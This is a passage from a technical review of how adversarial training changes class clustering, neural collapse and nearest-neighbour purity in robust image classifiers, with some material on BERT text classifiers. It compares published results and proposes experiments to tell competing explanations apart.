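Robust overfitting also limits how far the collapse result applies in practice. Rice and colleagues showed that stopping training early matched the gains of most newer training methods, so developers have a good reason to keep the checkpoint with the lowest robust error. That checkpoint probably comes well before the classes collapse, so many robust networks in use may have loose class clusters even on their training images.

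### Distances between and within classes

Several groups have reported loose or poorly separated classes after adversarial training, mostly to motivate a new training method. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe low similarity within classes and too little difference between them. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) also uses poor separability to explain why adversarial training gives weak results when some classes have far fewer images than others.

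Li and colleagues' evidence for a difference from standard training is weak because it consists of t-SNE plots of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also measured average similarities within and between classes, but only for ordinary adversarial training and their own method.

Park and colleagues rescaled penultimate-layer features to run from 0 to 1, then measured the distances between test and training images in that layer. The smallest distance between two classes ranged from 1.4 to 9.0 across class pairs after standard training, and from 1.0 to 8.0 after adversarial training. The largest distance within a class hardly changed, ranging from 20.2 to 23.5 after standard training and from 20.7 to 22.7 after adversarial training.

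Distances within classes can be larger than the gaps between them even when the classes don't overlap. The two tidy rows in the first table of arrangements, for example, are each 10 units long and only 5 units apart, and they don't overlap. So Park and colleagues' conclusion that a large part of the classes must overlap doesn't follow from the distances within classes being so much larger than the gaps. Each of these distances also depends on a single pair of images, so one mislabelled photograph could change it considerably. The small changes are therefore weak evidence either way.

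### Nearest neighbours of test images

Classifying each test image by the labels of its nearest training images gives more informative evidence. The accuracy of this method, like the share of neighbours with the same label, falls when classes mix but stays high when a class splits into pieces that don't mix with other classes, unless a piece contains almost no training images.

Park and colleagues used the single nearest training image. In *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (2023), Mi, Tang and colleagues used the 30 nearest and treated the resulting accuracy as a score for how well a network arranges its embeddings. All figures in the table are for clean test images.

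| Study and dataset | Training | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | standard | 92.87% | 92.65% |
| | Mądry's method | 83.77% | 81.80% |
| | TRADES, weight 1 | 86.49% | 86.93% |
| | TRADES, weight 6 | 80.84% | 81.15% |
| Mi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | standard | 94.46% | 94.94% |
| | Mądry's method | 86.69% | 86.51% |
| | TRADES, weight 6 | 84.42% | 85.58% |
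| Mi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | standard | 77.39% | 77.07% |
| | Mądry's method | 60.44% | 57.17% |
| | TRADES, weight 6 | 56.50% | 52.57% |

Neighbour accuracy drops by 8 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 for the networks trained with Mądry's method, and by 20 points on CIFAR-100. More test images therefore have neighbours from other classes. This supports the k\* finding that neighbourhoods become less pure, this time in the penultimate layer, and suggests that mixing between classes is at least part of the reason. None of these studies counted the pieces, so they can't show whether the number of pieces also rises.

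On CIFAR-10, neighbour accuracy stays within about two points of the network's own accuracy in every row. The loss of purity is about as large as the loss of clean accuracy, so both may reflect the same effect. On CIFAR-100, the robust networks' drop in neighbour accuracy is three to four points larger than their drop in clean accuracy. This could be an additional effect of adversarial training, but Mi and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for standard training and a much larger WideResNet for adversarial training, so the difference in architecture may have contributed. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by using one architecture throughout their comparison.

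Neighbour accuracy also tends to fall as adversarial training gets stronger. Mi and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-100 when they raised the TRADES penalty weight from 1 to 6, with either 5 or 50 neighbours. Park and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where neighbour accuracy fell from 86.93% to 81.15%. Clean accuracy fell almost as much, so even this series doesn't separate a loss of purity from an ordinary loss of accuracy.

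Comparing TRADES with Mądry's method also shows that collapse on training images predicts little about test images. With a weight of 6, TRADES leaves the training classes about ten times as variable as Mądry's method does in the experiments of Su and colleagues, but its neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images is within a point of Mądry's in both other studies. The comparison is rough because the lengths of training may differ.

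Park and colleagues also checked how often the nearest training image belongs to the class the network predicts. The figure was 96.5% for the standard network and 76.6% for the adversarially trained one. If the training images had collapsed onto their class means, the nearest image's class should nearly always match the prediction, because a collapsed network picks the class with the nearest mean. The 76.6% figure suggests that the adversarially trained network had not collapsed even on its training images.

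Training length may therefore explain much of the conflict between these studies and that of Su and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained for at most 120 epochs and kept the best checkpoint, and Mi and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in the experiments that measured neighbours. Neither group's models are likely to have reached the state that Su and colleagues' models reached after 400 epochs.

When Park and colleagues used the majority class of the 100 nearest training images instead of the class of the single nearest one, agreement with the adversarially trained network's prediction rose by 11 points, to 87.7%. In the standard network it rose by only 2 points. So in the adversarially trained network, the single nearest image often belongs to a different class even when most nearby images belong to the predicted class, which is a sign of mixing.

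### What happens when training restores the neighbourhoods

The new training methods also serve as experiments because they deliberately change how a robust network arranges its classes. Mi and colleagues train a standard network alongside the robust one. For every pair of images in a batch, they convert the similarity of the embeddings into a probability that one image is a neighbour of the other. A penalty pushes the robust network's probabilities towards those of the standard network.

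On CIFAR-100, adding this penalty to TRADES raised neighbour accuracy from 52.57% to 65.78%, clean accuracy from 56.50% to 65.28%, and accuracy under PGD attack from 30.93% to 33.97%. A network can therefore avoid much of the loss of purity without becoming less robust. Mi and colleagues also argue that the disrupted neighbourhoods cause the loss of clean accuracy. Their experiment can't establish this, because the penalty passes on information from a network with 77% accuracy, and that information could improve both predictions and neighbourhoods.

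Park and colleagues got a similar result without using a standard network as a guide. Their method searches for the perturbation that moves an image farthest from its own class and closest to the others, then trains the network to undo it. On CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than Mądry's method on both clean images (91.01% versus 83.77%) and images under PGD attack (57.77% versus 49.18%). The network's prediction matched the class of the nearest training image for 95.3% of clean test images, almost as often as in the standard network.

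The results of Li and colleagues fit the causal claim less well. Their method rewards similarity within classes and difference between them, and their similarity measurements confirm this effect. Combined with Mądry's method on a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 46.30% to 48.03%. But clean accuracy fell from 84.27% to 83.74%, and on SVHN from 91.49% to 89.95%. If weak clustering by class were the main reason for lower clean accuracy, strengthening it should have raised that accuracy.

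### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use neural collapse as a design goal rather than measuring it again under adversarial training, and they disagree about whether it is a good goal. *3D-ANC* (2025) pushes class centres towards equal spacing to make 3D object recognition more robust. *CCAR* (2026) argues against equal spacing because this arrangement spreads the information about each class over all dimensions. It instead gives each class its own block of dimensions, separated by regions of low activity that are supposed to absorb perturbations.

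*CÆNL* (2026), which uses neural collapse to guide the choice of training images, cites Su and colleagues as a reason to test robustness separately rather than infer it from compact features on clean images. The 2023 experiments by Su and colleagues still seem to be the most direct comparison of collapse in standard and adversarially trained networks.

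## Why adversarial training might loosen or merge classes

Robust networks place more clean test images next to images of other classes than standard networks do. Most of the proposed explanations predict this mixing. Only one explains why a class might split. It starts from the premise that some labels cover very different images, and the same reasoning can also predict that existing pieces of a class merge.

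### Giving up fragile features

A standard network uses any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that a tiny change to the image can reverse. A robust network can't rely on those patterns, so it has less information to tell classes apart. If the lost patterns matter most for distinguishing similar classes, those classes should overlap more, but the number of pieces each class is split into should stay the same.

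Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness can reduce accuracy, using an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each sample has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each a random number with a mean of $\eta$ times the label and variance 1.

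With $p = 0.95$, $d = 1{,}600$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the average of all 1,600 has the right sign more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift this average from 0.1 to −0.1, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong under attack. The same attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that uses that feature alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier leads to this accuracy, and that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this problem is at most 19% accurate under attack.

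We can treat the number each classifier computes as a one-dimensional embedding. After standard training, class +1 gathers around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the normalized variance $V$ is 0.016. After adversarial training, 95% of the class is at 1 and 5% is at −1, among the samples of the other class. $V$ rises to 0.059, and the average share of neighbours with a different label rises from almost zero to 9.5%. Some counting rules would report two pieces, but the smaller piece contains only misclassified samples.

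Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On MNIST, a standard linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while a robust one ignored pixels below a certain threshold. They also got a robust classifier from standard training by using only the more predictive pixels. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few training images, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, so it might also make class clusters tidier in that case.

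Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extended the account to image networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They use "non-robust features" to mean patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. They built one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. Standard training on the robust set produced a network with some robustness, and standard training on the non-robust set still gave good accuracy on ordinary images.

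*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible reason why similar classes in particular should overlap. It proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Cats and dogs have similar outlines, so a network that gives up these details would lose much of what distinguishes them, but much less of what distinguishes a cat from a truck.

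*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compares 18 ImageNet networks, argues that sensitivity to the differences between dog species improves accuracy but may also allow smaller perturbations to change the prediction. According to one curve fitted to these networks, the change per pixel needed to fool a network with 76% accuracy is about half that needed to fool one with 60%. The networks also differ in architecture, so the curve does not isolate the effect of this sensitivity.

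Results for individual classes fit the prediction of overlap better than a prediction of greater spread. In adversarially trained classifiers, *DAFA* (2024) found that classes closer to other classes tended to have lower accuracy, while the variance of a class showed no clear relation to its accuracy. But a class with close neighbours could also be hard for a standard network. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares standard and adversarial training, and reports that the variance in accuracy across CIFAR-10 classes was 28 times as large after adversarial training. However, that figure compares the robust network's accuracy under attack with the standard network's clean accuracy, so much of the difference may come from the attack.

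Two papers challenge this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights rather than non-robust features. To the extent that adversarial training removes these blind spots, the network need not lose any information about the classes.

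### Grouping related classes

Robust networks may also place similar classes close together, with cats near dogs and trucks near cars. Class means would then be unequally spaced, and overlap would occur mostly between similar classes. This would not explain why a single class might become looser or split.

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found the clearest evidence for this arrangement. They took trained networks and removed the activation functions and batch normalization, which left purely linear networks with the same weights. They also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Each class score in such a network is a weighted sum of the pixels, plus a constant. If $W_i$ is the list of pixel weights for class $i$, the correlation between two classes is

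$$C_{ij} = \frac{W_i^\top W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}.$$

In adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the correlations were close to 1 between two animal classes or two vehicle classes, and close to −1 between an animal class and a vehicle class. Standard networks did not show this pattern clearly. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in other datasets and in a classifier that was linear from the start.

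Removing the activation functions changes what a network computes, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about its embeddings. Bai and colleagues therefore also measured distances between the class means of the original networks. The means of related classes lay closer together in the robust networks, matching the division into animals and vehicles. Attacks on the robust ResNet-18 followed the same division. They could often make the network classify one animal as another, but almost never a vehicle as an animal.

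These measurements group whole classes and represent each one by a single list of weights or a single mean, so the result would be the same whether the cats formed one piece or five. The evidence is incomplete even for overlap. Bai and colleagues divided the distances from each class by the largest one, so cats can seem closer to dogs in the robust network only because they are farther from trucks. The distances also don't measure how far the cats scatter around their mean.

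Another experiment by Bai and colleagues allows a rough test on clean images. They took twenty CIFAR-100 categories from four broad groups, such as fish and flowers, and trained networks on some categories from each group with a small attack bound of 2/255. They report how often each network chose the right category and how often it chose the right group. The difference between the two rates is how often the network chose the right group but the wrong category.

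| Network | Training | Wrong category, right group | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | standard | 20.1% | 14.5% |
| | adversarial | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| ResNet-18 | standard | 20.3% | 9.1% |
| | adversarial | 19.2% | 12.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | standard | 18.8% | 7.7% |
| | adversarial | 17.3% | 9.8% |

Almost all the additional errors after adversarial training cross from one group to another. If adversarial training mainly merged related classes, errors within a group should have increased. This counts against the kinship explanation and against the idea that fragile features mostly separate similar classes. The evidence is limited because the attack bound was small and the percentages are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a test set of only 1,600 images. With a test set that size, the rise in errors between groups for ResNet-18 would be 48 images.

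Tests of the same networks on unfamiliar categories give some support for kinship. The robust ResNet-18 placed 82.5% of images in the right group and the standard one placed 80.75%, although the robust network did worse on the categories it had trained on. The robust DenseNet had a larger lead, 81% against 77.25%. These percentages are all multiples of 0.25%, which would fit a test set of 400 images, so the ResNet-18 lead may be only seven images.

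Bai and colleagues also deliberately strengthened the grouping of related classes by adding a penalty that pulls their scores towards a common average. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.20% to 85.43%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.58% to 47.21%. Bringing related classes together therefore doesn't necessarily make them harder to distinguish, and this grouping alone is a doubtful explanation for the loss of clean accuracy.

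The grouping may also be temporary. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they multiplied every entry of the embedding by its weight in the class score and averaged the result over attacked test images. Two classes share more features if their averages point in more similar directions.

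In a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, feature sharing between classes increased until epoch 108, when accuracy on attacked test images was highest, and then declined. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss function. Wheels help separate cars from animals, but they also raise the score for trucks. Once the loss is low, the network can lower it further only by relying on features unique to cars, such as roof shape. They found the decline across several datasets, architectures and kinds of attack. It was much weaker when the network trained on softened labels from another network, which give some probability to related classes.

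This timing would reconcile the grouping of related classes with neural collapse, which leaves all classes equally far apart. A robust network would group related classes around its best checkpoint and lose the grouping as it overfits. But shared features are again a property of whole classes, and Wei and colleagues measured them on attacked images, so clusters of clean images may change differently.

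*Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "clustering" in another sense. Jin, Zhang and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest class mean at every convolutional layer of adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The share of correct assignments rose with depth until it was close to the network's accuracy, which was 81% after 160 epochs of Mądry's method. Under an attack on the intermediate layers, the two no longer matched.

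Their result concerns how images cluster by class, not how related classes cluster together. It shows that most clean images in a robust network end up closest to their own class mean. But the comparison covers only different kinds of adversarial training, so it doesn't tell us how a standard network would compare. Also, even if a class splits into several clusters, the images in each cluster can still be closest to that class's mean.

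Robust networks also make asymmetric errors, which distances between class means cannot explain. *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) measured how often misclassified images were assigned to each class in six robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Images were most often mistaken for cats and airplanes. The classifiers had low accuracy on birds, deer and dogs, but few other images were mistaken for them. Under attack, many images of other classes were also mistaken for cats, and a targeted attack could make a classifier predict "cat" more easily than "deer".

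Medi and colleagues suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that the region for "cat" borders on those of almost all other classes. If so, spread would be a cause of overlap. This doesn't necessarily conflict with *DAFA*'s finding that variance is unrelated to accuracy, because a network could misclassify many other images as a widely spread class and still classify most of that class's own images correctly. However, Medi and colleagues did not measure the variance, and they studied only robust networks, so other images might be misclassified as cats after standard training too.

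### One label for unlike images

Kotyan and colleagues suggest that networks give up robust features to gather varied images under one label, which could explain how a class splits. For example, sailing boats and speedboats differ in shape but may share a fragile texture. A standard network can use the texture to group all boats together, but a robust network has to rely on shape, so it may split the class into sailing boats and speedboats.

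But adversarial training can also merge the pieces of a class if the fragile features distinguish images within it. Suppose a dog class contains two breeds that have the same outline and differ only in fine coat texture. A standard network might keep them apart, while a robust network that ignores the texture would merge them. The number of pieces in a class therefore depends on whether the fragile features are shared by the whole class or differ within it.

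| Fragile feature | Robust feature | Pieces after standard training | Pieces after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared by the class | differs within the class | 1 | 2 |
| differs within the class | shared by the class | 2 | 1 |

The table assumes that the network's embedding keeps any difference in the features it uses. A real network can discard differences that don't help it predict the label, and the loss pushes every image of a class in the same direction under both kinds of training. Whether a class stays in pieces then depends on how well this push brings its images together. When Yang and colleagues merged airplanes and dogs under one label, the two stayed apart even in a standard network. So fragile features do not always unite a varied class, although the explanation requires them to.

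The best evidence that robust networks might split varied classes comes from Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. They picked an image and looked up the images with the most similar logits. In a robust network, these neighbours closely resembled the first image in colour and shape, while in a standard network they looked different from one another but mostly belonged to the same class. A network that groups images by appearance could split the boat class, separating white boats on dark water from dark boats on a pale sea.

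Grouping images by background would also mix classes, since a bird against a blue sky looks more like an airplane against a blue sky than like a bird in a tree. The same cause could therefore split a class and make it overlap with others. But the observation rests on example images, and Seguin and colleagues call it only a promising lead.

They also have a quantitative result that supports this. They ranked the classes by score for each CIFAR-10 image, then compared the rankings across images of the same class. The rankings agreed less in robust networks than in standard ones. For example, a robust network might rank "truck" second for one car and "ship" second for another. The images of a class therefore vary more in the logit layer, though they could be spread out evenly rather than split into separate groups.

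Repeating the merged-class experiment with adversarial training would test the explanation more directly. If the explanation is right in its original form, the two halves of a merged class should lie farther apart after adversarial training, relative to the gaps within each half, and uniform classes should change much less.

### Smaller gaps between class scores

Robust networks are also less confident. Seguin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with standard and adversarial training and measured the logit gap, which is the difference between the two highest class scores. Most gaps in the robust networks were close to zero and few were larger than five, while gaps in the standard networks were much larger.

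Smaller gaps can lower neighbourhood purity only if they shrink proportionally more than the distances within a class. Halving all the logits would halve both the gaps and those distances, leaving k\* values unchanged because they don't depend on scale.

A simple bound shows how gaps and distances are related. Take a correctly classified cat with logits $z$ and gap $g$, and a correctly classified dog with logits $z'$ and gap $g'$. The cat's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by at least $g$, and for the dog the difference is at least $g'$ in the other direction. It follows that

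$$\|z - z'\| \ge \frac{g+g'}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The two images are at least 14.1 apart when the gaps are 10, but could be as close as 1.4 when the gaps are 1. Large gaps therefore guarantee some distance between classes, while small gaps allow classes to mix but don't force them to. Two classes could lie close to the boundary on opposite sides and still have pure neighbourhoods if the images within each class are even closer together.

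Misclassified images mix classes more directly. At the checkpoint that Seguin and colleagues used for most of their analysis, the robust network classified 74.0% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.5% for the standard network. More than a quarter of the test images therefore lie on the wrong side of a decision boundary in the robust network.

The distribution of the gaps may matter more for the k\* results than their average size. In robust networks, many gaps are near zero, with a long tail of larger ones. The confident images tend to show objects on plain backgrounds. If these images have pure neighbourhoods and the many uncertain ones don't, the class will count as "fractured" even if it is in one piece. The comparison of robust and standard ImageNet networks very probably used the logit layer, where this effect would be most direct.

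The gaps also change during training. In robust networks, the highest scores on training images stay low until late in training, then grow, while those on test images remain low and skewed. This matches how training classes collapse while test classes stay scattered, and it suggests that small gaps and loose clusters may both result from the network's uncertainty about new images.

Small gaps alone don't make a network robust either. Seguin and colleagues trained "student" networks on clean images to reproduce the logits of a robust "teacher", and altered those logits in several ways.

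| What the student had to reproduce | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| the robust teacher's logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| the top score, with the other scores shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| the same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| the robust teacher's scores, in a standard network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The last student learned the same small gaps as the first, but with different classes in second and third place, and it had no robustness. Correcting the teacher's mistakes on training images also removed almost all of the robustness. The student apparently needed information about which wrong classes each image resembles. Some overlap between classes might therefore carry useful information rather than being mere damage. The experiment covers only robustness that one network passes to another through clean images, so it does not show that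 a network trained directly on attacks needs the same overlap.

### Intrinsic dimension, and why text networks differ

Adversarial training usually makes image networks much more robust but less accurate on clean data. In text networks such as BERT, which encode a whole passage to classify it, robustness improves less and clean accuracy hardly changes. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the intrinsic dimension of the data at each layer, which is the smallest number of variables needed to describe the data. For example, a curved line in 64-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

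*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that if the intrinsic dimension is low compared with the width of the layer, a perturbation will probably push a sample away from the region that real data occupy. Training on such samples improves robustness. If the intrinsic dimension is relatively high, perturbed samples tend to stay in that region, and training on them improves accuracy on clean data instead. The relative dimension was low in the early layers of the image networks and of text generators such as LLaMA-2, but in the late layers of BERT and RoBERTa.

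Intrinsic dimension says almost nothing about the pieces of a class. Altinisik and colleagues estimate it from the ratio $\mu$ between the distances to a sample's second-nearest and nearest neighbours. For dimension $I$, this ratio has the density

$$f(\mu) = I\,\mu^{-(I+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

If $I = 1$, half of the samples have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest, compared with only about one in a thousand if $I = 10$. Both neighbours normally come from the same piece as the sample, so eight well-separated pieces give nearly the same estimate as one. The estimate also doesn't use class labels, so it can't detect overlap between classes.

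In the 2024 version, Altinisik and colleagues froze the layers of BERT and RoBERTa that produce the vector summarizing the text, perturbed that vector, and trained only the classifier that follows. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, BERT's average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose from 34.2% to 73.5%, while clean accuracy went from 94.5% to 94.6%. Because the earlier layers were frozen, the text vectors of clean articles and their class clusters stayed exactly the same, even though the network became much more robust.

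So robustness does not always require a change in the clusters. This result may not carry over to image networks. In those networks, Altinisik and colleagues found the lowest relative dimension in the first layer, so their method amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Text networks trained adversarially from the first layer would still make a useful comparison, because their clean accuracy changes little. If their neighbourhoods became less pure, lower accuracy could not be the reason.

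### Predictions that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ most clearly in which images should become neighbours and in whether the number of pieces should change.

| Explanation | New neighbours of a bird | Spread within a class | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fragile features | classes that differ from birds in small details | may rise | unchanged |
| Kinship | other animals | no prediction | unchanged |
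| Unlike images under one label | images of similar colour and shape, including airplanes | rises if the class splits | more or fewer, mainly in varied classes |
| Smaller score gaps | classes with the next-highest scores | rises only relative to separation | unchanged |

Researchers can use existing networks to test whether adversarial training mixes only related classes. They can take the embeddings of a robust and a standard CIFAR-10 network, replace the ten labels with "animal" and "vehicle", and recompute the share of neighbours with a different label. If robust networks mix only related classes, the difference between the two networks should almost disappear. If they arrange images by appearance, birds and airplanes should still mix and much of the difference should remain. The second outcome is somewhat more likely, because the networks of Bai and colleagues made errors between the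 two groups.

The timing of changes in class overlap would help show whether the overlap comes from shared features or from the loss of fragile ones. Overlap caused by shared features should peak around the most robust checkpoint and then decline, even if the attack bound stays the same. Overlap caused by the loss of fragile features should persist, because those features remain unusable while the attacks continue. The test requires held-out images because the training images of all classes eventually collapse under Mądry's method.

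The effect of smaller score gaps should be strongest in the logit layer. If purity falls there but not in the penultimate layer, the cause is how the last layer combines the features. But nearest-neighbour classification is already less accurate in the penultimate layer, so the last layer is unlikely to be the full explanation.

A change in the number of pieces would be the most informative result, because only the explanation based on unlike images predicts one. If that explanation is right, the pieces should differ in robust features such as shape. For example, if boats split into sailing boats and speedboats in the robust network but not in the standard one, that would support the idea that fragile features had kept the class in one piece. If the pieces matched no visible difference between images and changed from one training run to the next, none of these explanations would account for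 them.
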